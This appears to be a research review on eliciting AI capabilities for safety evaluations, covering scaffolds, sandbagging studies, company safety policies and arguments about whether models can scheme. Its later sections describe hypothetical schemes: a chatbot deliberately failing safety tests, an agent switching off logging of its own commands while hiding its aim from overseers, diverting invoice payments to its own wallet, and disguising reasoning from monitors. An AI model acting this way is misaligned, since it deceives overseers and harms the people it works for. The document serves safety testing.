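Models gain from resubmitting answers even without feedback, but an evaluator that knows the answer can add much more. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to teams of three agents running the same model. One agent acted as a reviewer and decided when to submit. After a wrong answer, an evaluator with access to the solution returned a verdict and a hint. Reviewers often held answers back, and in one set of 400 problems the team eventually corrected only 20% of its wrong first answers. When the researchers forced the team to submit in every round, it corrected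 61%, with the same model and role instructions.

The content of the feedback also affects the score. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview had to turn written descriptions into text-matching patterns. It solved 5 of 30 tasks on its first attempt. With up to four attempts, it solved 8 when asked to correct itself, 7 when told how many hidden checks it had failed, and 27 when shown specific cases that its pattern got wrong. The checker found the mistakes, but the model still had to repair them, so the score of 27 is good evidence that it can use a counterexample.

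### Answers found by searching

A model with search can look up answers on a test meant to measure its reasoning. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak that a search may turn up: pages about the benchmark, the source or wording of the question, and the question together with its answer. In the study, a research agent could find online answers to nearly a quarter of the medical exam questions in an older benchmark. Once it had found an answer, it usually abandoned its own reasoning and was right more than 95% of the time.

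The effect on total scores was smaller, at most 4%. On 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, search raised the agent's score from 15.4% to 24.8%, so leaks probably explain less than half of that gain.

A model that used a leak may not have needed it. Anthropic found 11 problems on BrowseComp that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in an unintended way. When the company blocked the leaks and reran the problems, the model still solved 8. In the same check on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 of 11 answers remained correct.

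On a test of self-knowledge, the answer may leak through a document about the model. Models often need such a document to answer correctly. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, and *STEMMA* (2026) found that mistaken models mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Reasoning models seem to do better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four of them gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, while models without reasoning seemed unsure of their identity.

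A model from a small company might wrongly name Anthropic as its developer. With a search tool it may give the right answer, but it needs a name to search for. If the system prompt contains the model's name, one search will probably find the developer. If not, the model may look up Claude, because it misidentifies itself as Claude, and return the wrong company with a citation. The augmented score then depends on whether the prompt includes the model's name.

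Even a correct lookup leaves open whether the model would use the fact when it mattered. Suppose an agent comes across a memo announcing that all models from one named developer will go offline on Friday. The memo affects the agent only if that developer trained it. Four versions of the test would measure different things:

| Test | What a success is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Direct question, no tools | The model knows its developer |
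| Direct question, search tool | It can find its developer when asked |
| Memo, search tool, instruction to check who trained it | It can use the fact once told that it matters |
| Memo, search tool, no such instruction | It can notice that it needs the fact, find it and use it |

If a model failed the direct question without tools but passed the memo test with no instruction, its bare self-knowledge score would understate how well it could act on its situation. Knowledge scores can also overstate the ability to act. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always identified what the people in its stories knew but failed to use that information, and the agents with memory described earlier often retrieved a correct value without acting on it.

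### Attributing a gain to the model or the scaffold

The most direct control is to remove one part of the scaffold at a time and see how far the score falls. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, combine this with a control for extra computation. They studied scaffolds that an AI system had improved automatically, and they split each gain into three parts:

- shortcuts = score of the improved scaffold − its score with the shortcuts disabled
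- extra computation = score of the original scaffold with an equal compute budget − its ordinary score
- remainder = score of the improved scaffold with the shortcuts disabled − score of the original with an equal compute budget

Suppose the original scaffold scores 40 and the improved one, which uses a larger computation budget, scores 80. The original scores 50 when given the same larger budget, and the improved one scores 65 without its shortcuts. Of the 40-point gain, 10 points then come from computation and 15 from shortcuts. The remaining 15 points are an upper limit on real improvement, because the search for shortcuts may have missed some.

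In the 21 settings with a clear gain, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. In one mathematics benchmark, the correct option in 21 of 35 questions was a statement that another option was true but a stronger result could be proved. All three methods of improving scaffolds found this pattern. New questions from the same source didn't expose the problem, because many contained the same option. A model with 0.8 billion parameters got all 53 of those right, but only 22 of the 71 others. The 54% and 14% averages probably overstate the problem for ordinary scaffolds, which aren't tuned so closely to a few dozen questions.

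Testers can also give the same scaffold to a weaker model, or run it with no model at all. If the score barely changes, it comes mostly from the scaffold, as with the ComtradeBench script. In one of Ding and colleagues' settings, a scaffold of 503 lines of code raised the success rate on household tasks in a text-based simulation from 0% to 100% without ever calling the model. A large drop with a weaker model is less conclusive, because that model may fail at something mechanical, such as the required answer format.

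Scoring the first answer as well as the best one separates the model's judgment from the benefit of repeated attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested automatically improved scaffolds on command-line tasks, with test results as feedback. The average first-attempt score rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, while the best-of-five score was 79.0%. Five independent attempts with the original scaffold scored higher, at 82.0%.

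Finally, a tester can check whether the model builds the aid itself. GPT-5.4-mini gained 19.3 points from scaffolds it built, half of what it gained from scaffolds built by GPT-5.5. The smaller gain is better evidence of GPT-5.4-mini's own ability, although the model had sample answers and explicit instructions to build a scaffold. On MuMA-ToM, the benchmark that was hardest to reduce to rules, its own scaffolds added less than one point and GPT-5.5's added 39, so nearly all of the larger gain depended on GPT-5.5 building the scaffold. A stricter test for a precursor would give the agent a long task and an empty folder, and check whether it starts keeping notes or writes a checking program without being asked.

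### Help that the scenario also supplies

Whether a score overstates ability depends on the claim it is used to support, and a claim about a deployed agent covers the scaffold as well as the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a software engineering benchmark in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A company that uses the model in Claude Code is dealing with the stronger agent, wherever the extra 9.5 points came from. Likewise, if an agent inside a company can search the web, it makes little difference to a scheming scenario whether the agent already knows who trained it or has to look it up.

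This reply works only for help that the agent would have in deployment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly proposes that a test should pass the results of hidden checks to the agent only if the deployed system has an equivalent channel. A deployed agent can often rerun its code or search for a document, but someone is much less likely to tell it that a hidden limit applies to it, or show it exactly which of its attempts to mislead an overseer failed. An insight from a scaffold's author is harder to rule out, because a company might well have a strong model write the scaffolds for its weaker ones.

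## How close do testers come to a model's best performance?

A test can also understate what a model can do. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, bugs that let a program write past the memory set aside for it. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, and the model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and 100% with several.

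In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use this case to argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. The scaffold may account for part of the improvement, but 5% would still have been a serious underestimate of the most an attacker could get out of GPT-4 Turbo.

### What a failed test is evidence of

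A model that passes a test can do the task in at least one set-up, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack the ability. It may have misread the prompt, needed a tool it didn't have, run out of tokens, been unlucky or held back on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best set-up.

Bad luck is the easiest explanation to check. On MISR's hardest tasks, agents failed all ten attempts. That doesn't rule out a success rate as high as 26%, because an agent with that rate would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. A hundred straight failures would rule out rates above about 3% at the same level of confidence. Both limits hold only for the prompt, tools and budget that the tester used.

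The tester can also check whether more effort still raises the score. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, as it was for several models in the tests of large token budgets, it is probably not the model's best. If the score levels off, more effort of the same kind is unlikely to help, but a different approach might. HealthBench scores, for instance, levelled off early but rose considerably when ten short runs replaced one long one. A score could also level off because the model is deliberately holding back.

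Failed attempts to bring out an ability are stronger evidence that a model lacks it when the methods work in different ways. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and tries a method that would bring it out 60% of the time if the model had it. If the method fails, the probability that the model has the ability falls to 29%. If three independent methods with that success rate all fail, it falls to 6%. But if the three methods share a weakness, such as depending on the model's cooperation, the second and third failures add little evidence, and the probability stays near 29%.

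*Fine-tuning*, or training the model further on examples of the task, should depend less on the model's cooperation. It changes the model, so it isn't an augmentation, but it helps show what the original model could do. If the model scores high on a hard task after training on only a handful of examples, it probably had most of the ability already. If it still fails after training on many good examples, there is a much stronger case that it lacks the ability.

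But fine-tuning requires examples. Barnett and Thiergart note that testers can collect known software vulnerabilities but can't train a model on a kind of attack that no human has discovered. They also warn that a model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might learn the missing pieces from its context while it works.

They conclude that a failed test is not, by itself, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. This holds for a single test, but failures from several independent methods can together be much stronger evidence. Their argument is most convincing for abilities that people can't demonstrate and for models that may be working against the test. A misaligned system might also use abilities that no human tester has brought out.

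### Models trained to hide an ability

Testers rarely know how close they have come to a model's best performance, because they don't know what its best performance is. Some researchers get around this by training models to hide an ability. A *password-locked* model does a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. The researchers try to restore its performance without the password, then compare the result with its score when given the password.

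*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow domain. Such narrow examples could hardly have taught the model everything else it could then do, so the training probably uncovered an existing ability. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, often worked but was less reliable.

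*The Elicitation Game* introduced models that are harder to unlock, made with a technique called circuit-breaking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which also uses both password-locked and circuit-broken models, explains the difference. Password-locking trains a model to give different answers with and without the password. Circuit-breaking also trains the model's internal representations to differ.

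*The Elicitation Game* compared prompting and fine-tuning with *activation steering*, which alters the numbers inside a network while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the actual ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. The results also suggest that combining techniques helps, and the paper recommends fine-tuning whenever possible.

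A tester who tried only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that prompting was enough. Many self-knowledge tests are multiple-choice, while tests of planning and self-reasoning often involve writing commands or code. Prompting may therefore work better for self-knowledge than for the other precursors, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

If a model may be underperforming on purpose, failing under many different prompts is weak evidence that it can't do the task. Giving it more tools or tokens doesn't solve the problem, because it can still underperform with them. Results after fine-tuning should count for more. Outside testers who can reach a model only through its developer's interface may be unable to fine-tune it, so they may have to rely on the developer for the strongest evidence.

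Even fine-tuning may work less well on a real schemer than these experiments suggest. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which testers tried to detect models that were deliberately underperforming, warns that it may be easier to get full performance from password-locked models than from models that hold back because of goals they developed in training or reasoning they do during the test. The study had only ten specially trained models and one team of testers, too few to estimate how often detection would succeed. Its tasks also had clear correct answers, and underperformance may be harder to spot on open-ended ones.

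Testers of an ordinary model also have no password and therefore no target score. For this reason, the attention-head study worked without the password when it looked for the parts of the network that hid its models' abilities. It compared a locked model's ordinary answers with those the model gave when the researchers supplied the opening of the response, which partly restored the hidden ability, and used the difference to guide the search.

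### What testers do in practice

The AI Security Institute uses a checklist for its elicitation experiments. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep the tasks used to develop a method out of the final test. They then look for and fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try to cover every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought. They report both the methods that worked and those that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

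Recording failed methods also helps to interpret a low score. A tester learns little when a model fails after one prompt, but if it fails after twenty documented variations and the last fifteen made no difference, the tester can at least show that prompting had stopped helping.

The Institute acknowledges that elicitation is partly a craft and that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. It also varies how much effort it puts into elicitation to represent different attackers, since a criminal with little technical skill would get less out of a model than a well-funded team. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

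Companies have not always made this much effort. In the October 2024 entry of its public record of safety policy changes, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain of thought or choosing the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' abilities was low, and said it had begun to track such gaps.

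In 2025, critics of company safety reports complained that developers still withheld useful tools or allowed only one attempt when testing models. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one of its models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, although METR had previously obtained 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Critics also complained that companies often didn't explain what score would have counted as dangerous, so readers can't tell whether 0.15 is reassuring or whether 0.72 would have changed the decision.

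A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that developers should fine-tune versions of their models for specific dangerous tasks and test those. At the time, only OpenAI had committed to this, and there was limited evidence that it had followed through. One reader replied that even these versions would not be the most capable, because people keep building better scaffolds after a model's release. Fine-tuning at release can reduce the gap between tested and later performance but can't remove it, so a developer would have to repeat important tests as scaffolds improve.

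### Which models and settings researchers report

Academic studies pose a similar problem because they often test older models and don't report the settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, programming and education. The researchers used a language model to extract details from the papers and checked a sample of the results by hand.

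The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, was used to measure how far the tested models were behind the best ones. The index sets GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9) scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0). A new major generation of the same kind of model scores about 12 points higher than the previous one on average, but this is based on only four pairs, with gaps of 10 to 16 points.

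For each paper, the gap is

gap = ECI of the best model publicly available at the time of the test − ECI of the best model the paper tested

The median gap was 10.45 points, or nearly one generation, across the 12,668 papers for which Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate it. They estimate that the gap is growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers don't report. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that undated tests took place 180 days before publication.

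| Papers and assumed delay | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| All, tests on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| All, tests 180 days earlier | 10.45 |
| All, tests 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state the test date | 3.52 |

The first three rows use a stated test date where the researchers found one. The last row requires no guesses about dates and suggests the typical gap could be closer to a third of a generation. But it covers only 746 papers, and they may not be typical. For instance, medical papers are much more likely than programming papers to give a test date (28% versus 5%).

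The audit found no clear evidence that papers with negative findings about AI tend to test weaker models. The gap was on average 0.29 points smaller in negative papers than in positive ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

An ECI gap compares two models and doesn't measure how well researchers elicited either of them. Unreported settings are a bigger problem for judging elicitation. Among papers that tested models capable of reasoning, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21% of retrievable full texts reported whether reasoning was on. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that could use tools reported whether the models had any. Readers usually can't tell whether a score comes from a model alone or one with added reasoning or tools, even though about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general.

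These settings may matter more than the age of the model. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR in which elicitation affected results on some agent tasks much more than the model version did. They also give an illustration from a programming benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% with extended reasoning. Nine successive downgrades, such as an older model, no tools and a simpler scaffold, reduce this to an estimated 9.9%.

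The illustration shows how modest losses can multiply. If each of nine changes left 90% of the previous score, the final score would be only 39% of the original. The 9.9% was not measured on any one system. Only three of the nine steps come from direct comparisons on that benchmark, and each of those comparisons also involves a change of model. A tester therefore can't use the illustration to estimate how much a model's score without tools or reasoning understates what the same model could do with them.

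### Elicitation and margins in company policies

A developer that knows its tests may miss something can leave a margin by treating a model as dangerous before its measured score reaches the threshold. The table compares what two companies have required. The latest Anthropic entry is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July. The OpenAI entry is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations.

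| Policy | Elicitation effort | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1% of compute | Sixfold buffer |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Match the expected efforts of potential adversaries | Informal estimates of how further scaling and research will affect results |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | State-of-the-art evaluations, with one-time results treated as a lower bound | "Appropriate safety margins", with no figure |

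Anthropic dropped its two numbers in 2024 because specific methods could become outdated and the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine the right buffer. It had also found the buffer hard to apply. In one area, its tests were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

That buffer, which allowed for a sixfold increase in scale, may also be too small given the AI Security Institute's figure. If better elicitation can be worth five to twenty times as much training compute, it could use up most or all of such a buffer without any new training.

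In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. The July 2026 version relies on published Risk Reports, in which Anthropic presents its evidence and arguments about the level of risk. The policy commits the company to "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, but Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This only partly answers the critics. A developer can use a report to explain why a score is reassuring, but a threshold written afterwards constrains the developer less than one written in advance.

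For AI systems that could sabotage a developer's work, Anthropic's policy also recommends that companies make a strong argument that serious sabotage will not happen. One likely component is an assessment showing that a model can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which would usually mean sabotage that nobody notices. This requires an upper bound on the model's ability, which Barnett and Thiergart argue tests can't establish. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation but says it can't guarantee this, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

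OpenAI's framework says the company has in some cases treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI has treated one-time elicitation as a lower bound since at least the 2025 version of its internal safety policy, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI applied this rule to its Astra model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its policy. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level. A developer that waited for proof would have had over three weeks less to prepare safeguards.

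OpenAI judged Astra's ability with "the right tools and access". This follows the Critical cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which refers to a "tool-augmented model". The loss-of-control levels in the newer governance framework, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory, are less specific. The lowest covers a model that shows basic situational awareness when elicited and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. The middle level requires, among other things, that a model can reliably evade detection, including by people or software reading its chain of thought. Neither level specifies the tools, scaffold or token budget for the test, so two testers could place the same model at different levels without disagreeing about any result.

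The *Preparedness Framework* also covers models that underperform on purpose. OpenAI should either elicit their real performance or use a conservative upper bound on it. The upper bound is hard to set, since a tester who can't elicit the real performance has little to base it on. The tester could assume that the model is at least as capable as earlier models of similar size and training, and add a margin. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

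The governance framework is also OpenAI's public summary under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, so the company's statements about lower bounds and margins are part of what it tells European regulators. They set out a principle that regulators can hold the company to, but they don't include a number for checking a particular test.

Google DeepMind's original Frontier Safety Framework, like Anthropic's first policy, discussed a safety buffer between the warning signs that testers look for and the dangerous abilities themselves. Barnett and Thiergart object that such a buffer works only if the warning signs appear clearly before the dangerous abilities do. A better scaffold or prompting method might make both appear at once. For example, a new scaffold that let agents pass self-reasoning tests after failing every one might also let them carry out the scheme that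 the tests were meant to warn of.

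## Should a scheming scenario be judged by bare or augmented ability?

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model couldn't carry out a particular scheme. The model fails the precursor tests when it must answer at once, but passes them when it can reason in writing, run commands and keep notes. The developer could use the highest score anyone has obtained, because a claim about what a model can't do needs an upper bound. It could use the score without these aids if the scheme would fail as soon as the model wrote its reasoning down. Or it could break the scheme into steps and test the model on each one with the aids it would have at that point.

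### What an inability argument claims

Balesni and colleagues divide the risk from scheming into three factors:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it schemes)

An unacceptable outcome might be an AI system secretly corrupting the training data of its developer's next model. Balesni and colleagues expect any actual numbers to be badly calibrated for now, and use the formula mainly to organise the argument. The formula still shows how much the choice of score can matter. Suppose the second factor is 20% and the third is 50%. The total risk is then 0.5% if a bare score leads the tester to put the first factor at 5%, and 8% if an augmented score leads the tester to put it at 80%.

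An argument from scheming inability is meant to show that the first factor is small. The relevant ability is *scheming reasoning*, which has two parts. Given a goal and a strong incentive to scheme, the system must first realise that someone with opposing goals can use oversight to interfere with it. It must then realise that it should play along for now, weaken or evade the oversight, or change the other party's goals, and be able to do so. The definition therefore covers carrying out the strategy as well as thinking of it. A model that realises it should evade a monitor, but can't find the monitor without a command line, has only part of the ability.

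The argument also depends on the assumption that a system without scheming reasoning won't cause the harms a schemer would. But Balesni and colleagues point out that a person or another AI system could fine-tune a model to plant vulnerabilities in code, without the model having to think of the plan itself. A scaffold whose prompts contained the plan could presumably have the same effect.

A model may be unable to do the reasoning that scheming requires, either in any setting or only in a particular deployment. As an example of the deployment-specific case, Balesni and colleagues give a deployment that doesn't let the model produce intermediate outputs. A developer could then defend using a model to sort messages with one-word answers, even if the same model could scheme when deployed as an agent.

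The paper also describes an imaginary case in which the argument fails. An agent inside an AI company builds training datasets for other models. It can run code, read the company's code and chat messages, and do tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours. It might replace some payment addresses in a dataset of invoices with the address of a cryptocurrency wallet it controls. To avoid underestimating the model, the developer fine-tunes it on a random half of the tests for scheming reasoning and scores it on the other half. The model does well when it can reason openly and shows a basic ability to disguise its reasoning. Because people don't always read this agent's reasoning, it could scheme without anyone noticing, so the developer can't claim that it is unable to scheme.

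The developer could still argue that the agent could not do the damage even if it schemed. To test this, the developer simulates the deployment and tells the agent to attempt the wallet attack. In the example, the agent succeeds about half the time, so this argument fails too.

### The case for the highest score

Any inability argument assumes, among other things, what Balesni and colleagues call sufficient elicitation. Testers must bring out performance close to the model's ceiling, or know how to estimate the ceiling from the performance they observe, for example from how much elicitation methods have improved in the past. Balesni and colleagues recommend using the best available scaffolds, repeatedly finding and fixing the model's mistakes, and fine-tuning on correct examples where possible.

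The best argument for always using the highest augmented score is that a score that is too low may lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, while one that is too high leads the developer to waste some effort on safeguards it didn't need.

If a model lacks scheming reasoning, the developer can argue that it isn't failing other tests on purpose. But using that argument to defend a low score on the tests of scheming reasoning would be circular, so those tests need some other protection against deliberate failure, such as hard elicitation.

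However, Balesni and colleagues also describe the target as the model's "maximum realistic capabilities", and "realistic" limits which aids should count. For example, GPT-5.4-mini's 87.5% on theory of mind should count only if the model would have scaffolds like the ones GPT-5.5 built for it. A developer that always used the highest score would also have to treat a one-reply chatbot and an agent with a command line as equally capable if they ran on the same model, so the score would not help decide which needs closer supervision.

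The highest score is a better choice when the developer can't foresee how the model will be deployed. A company that publishes a model's weights, or sells access to other companies that write their own scaffolds, has no fixed list of aids to test with.

### Elicitation when the model is the actor

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two purposes of elicitation that testers often combine. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most dangerous performance a person could get from a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates the most dangerous performance that inputs during deployment could trigger. For example, an email might convince an agent that it is no longer being tested and lead it to stop holding back.

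In both cases the tester replaces the real threat with something at least as dangerous. For human attackers, the substitute is a *red team*, a group that attacks the system on the developer's behalf. Redwood Research gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors, who probably outmatch the lone terrorists they stand in for but would not outmatch everyone who works on machine learning. In the second case, the tester builds a model that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could in deployment, for instance by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task.

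Generalization-bounding elicitation is more relevant when the model itself is the actor, because a scheming agent has no outside attacker to write a better scaffold for it. The tester should therefore give the model the aids it would have in deployment and try as hard as possible to remove anything that keeps it from using them well. Searching over every scaffold that people could write is better suited to estimating the risk of misuse.

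This distinction weakens if the agent can write scaffolds. An agent that can start copies of itself and write their prompts may be able to do what a human attacker would otherwise do for it. For instance, GPT-5.4-mini improved its theory-of-mind score with scaffolds it built itself. The tester also has to estimate how well such an agent can build scaffolds.

People may be poor stand-ins for a model in that role. Redwood Research notes that agents on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, ran the scoring function about eight times as often as human participants. A model might also be better than any red team at finding a signal that persuades another copy of itself to cooperate. If testers try only the strategies a person would choose, they can underestimate the model even when it has the right tools.

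### When the reasoning must leave no text

One argument for using the bare score is that a model that needs to write down a scheme will probably expose it if people or software read everything the model writes. Balesni and colleagues say that scheming would be much easier to detect in systems that can reason only in readable language.

They distinguish three forms of scheming reasoning by how easily an overseer could detect them:

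| Form | What the overseer can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | The scheming is plain in the model's output | The model writes that it intends to deceive its user |
| Obfuscated | The output contains the reasoning, but in disguise | The model uses a code or gives ordinary words a private meaning |
| Hidden | The scheming leaves no output that an overseer sees | The model reasons inside the network, or in a scratchpad that nobody reads |

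The last row combines two cases that need different tests. The bare score is appropriate for a model that schemes inside the network, because it has only its unwritten reasoning. If the model has a scratchpad that nobody reads, the augmented score applies, because the model can write at any length while its reasoning stays just as hidden. A developer that relies on a bare score therefore has to show that someone reads what the model writes and would act on it.

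Current evidence gives this position some support. METR (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning is likely to work. That fits GPT-5.5's time horizon of about three minutes without written reasoning. But METR also found that real monitoring systems varied in quality and agents could disable or fool them.

A bare test still requires elicitation. Filler tokens and repeated questions can raise a model's score without any written reasoning, so the first bare score may be well below the model's best. The tester needs an upper bound on what the model can do without written reasoning, just as someone who judges by the highest score needs an upper bound on its ability in general.

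Fine-tuning exposes deliberate failure most reliably when the training and test tasks come from the same distribution, because a model that did its best on the training tasks would then find it hard to fail the test tasks. Balesni and colleagues note that this condition is easy to meet with multiple-choice questions that the model answers immediately. It is harder when the model writes a chain of thought or takes many steps, because it continues a demonstrator's text in training but its own in the test. Redwood Research warns that a schemer might recognise the difference, imitate the demonstrations during training, and underperform in the test. An upper bound on a bare score is therefore easier to defend than one on an augmented score.

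Bare scores don't measure obfuscated reasoning, in which the model writes out its intermediate results but disguises them. Testing for it requires letting the model write and checking whether it can solve the task without alerting a monitor that reads the text. A model with a low bare score might still pass this test.

### Matching the score to each step

Matching requires a clear account of which aids the model has. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, use the term *affordances* for the resources and opportunities in a system's surroundings, such as an internet connection. They then define three sets of capabilities:

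- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do with any imaginable affordances.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with affordances that it could obtain from its present situation.

For example, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web could find an online calculator, so six-digit addition is among its reachable capabilities. The highest augmented score comes closest to measuring absolute capabilities, and a test with exactly the aids the model has in deployment measures contextual ones.

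The table applies matching to three invented cases. In the first, a chatbot without tools, memory or prior reasoning tries to answer badly if a question comes from a safety tester. In the second, a coding agent tries to switch off the logging of its own commands over two days, and nobody reads its reasoning or notes. In the third, the same agent attempts the same thing while overseers read everything it writes, so its aim must never appear in text.

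| Case | Step | Aids it can use | Score to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, one reply | Recognise the question as a test | The prompt | Bare |
| Chatbot, one reply | Write a wrong answer that looks honest | The prompt and the reply so far | One written reply, no prior reasoning |
| Coding agent | Find the logging settings | Written reasoning, command line | Augmented |
| Coding agent | Change them and check the result | Written reasoning, command line, feedback | Augmented, repeated attempts |
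| Coding agent | Continue the next day | Notes from the first day | Augmented, with memory |
| Coding agent | Get the change past a reviewer | Written reasoning, but no feedback | Augmented, first attempt only |
| Plan never in text | Decide to switch off the logging | Nothing it can write openly | Bare, with ordinary text as filler |
| Plan never in text | Make the change during a legitimate repair | Written reasoning about the repair, command line | Augmented |
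| Plan never in text | Recover the aim the next day | Notes about the repair only | Bare, with those notes in the prompt |

The chatbot rows depend on how the product works. Most current models reason before they reply. If the chatbot does too, its score with a chain of thought applies to both steps. If the developer also reads that reasoning, the chatbot has to decide to fail the test without writing that decision down, like the agent whose plan must never appear in text.

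The third case needs an augmented score for the work the agent can do openly and a bare score for the reasoning it must hide. The agent can do most of the work openly, because an ordinary repair to a logging system also involves finding the settings and working out who receives the alerts. It only has to avoid writing down the connection between the repair and its real aim. That connection may be as short as a two-hop question, linking the setting to the logs and the logs to the agent's risk of being caught. An agent that can't plan the whole scheme without writing it down could therefore still manage the part it has to hide.

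A calculation shows how much the three positions can differ. Suppose a scheme has four independent steps, one of which must leave no text. The model succeeds at each step 90% of the time with its aids and 20% of the time without them.

| Scores used | Chance that the whole scheme succeeds |
|---|---|
| Augmented score at every step | 0.9⁴ = 66% |
| Bare score at every step | 0.2⁴ = 0.16% |
| Bare score at the hidden step, augmented at the others | 0.2 × 0.9³ = 15% |

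Compared with matching, applying the bare score to the whole scheme makes it look about ninety times less likely, and applying the augmented score makes it look more than four times as likely.

Even 15% may be too low for an agent that works every day. If the agent fails to think of the scheme in one session, it does nothing suspicious, so nobody notices. If it has an independent 20% chance of thinking of it in each session, it has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten sessions. The sessions may not be independent, because a model that can't make the connection in one may be equally unable to make it in the next. But the tester should still consider how many opportunities the scenario provides, as well as how often the model succeeds on one.

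Matching also depends on the tester's list of steps, which may leave out a route that the model would take. Testers can check the list by running the whole scenario with the same aids, as in Balesni and colleagues' simulated wallet attack, and comparing the result with what the separate steps predict. If the agent succeeds much more often than predicted, the list is probably wrong. This test is harder to build for a plan that must never appear in text, because telling the agent to attempt the scheme puts the aim in its prompt and supplies the decision it would have to reach without writing.

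### Aids that nobody provided

The most serious objection to matching is that an agent may not be limited to the aids its developer gave it. Balesni and colleagues themselves say it becomes hard to argue that a system can't do something because it lacks access, since a highly autonomous system could gain that access without anyone intending it to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

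The imaginary wallet attack contains a less obvious example, in which the agent reasons that the wallet's credentials will stay in its action logs, where a later copy of the agent might find them. The company keeps those logs for its own purposes, but they would also serve as memory. A tester who saw no memory tool among the agent's tools might have tested the agent without memory and concluded that it couldn't return to the plan.

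This objection rules out matching the test to a list of official tools. The developer can instead match it to the model's reachable capabilities, and so may not have to go back to using the highest possible score. If an agent can run commands on a computer where other agents also store files, the tester should assume that it can leave messages there. If a chatbot returns one reply and has no connection to anything else, it may have no way to acquire a search tool while replying, in which case its reachable and contextual capabilities are almost the same.

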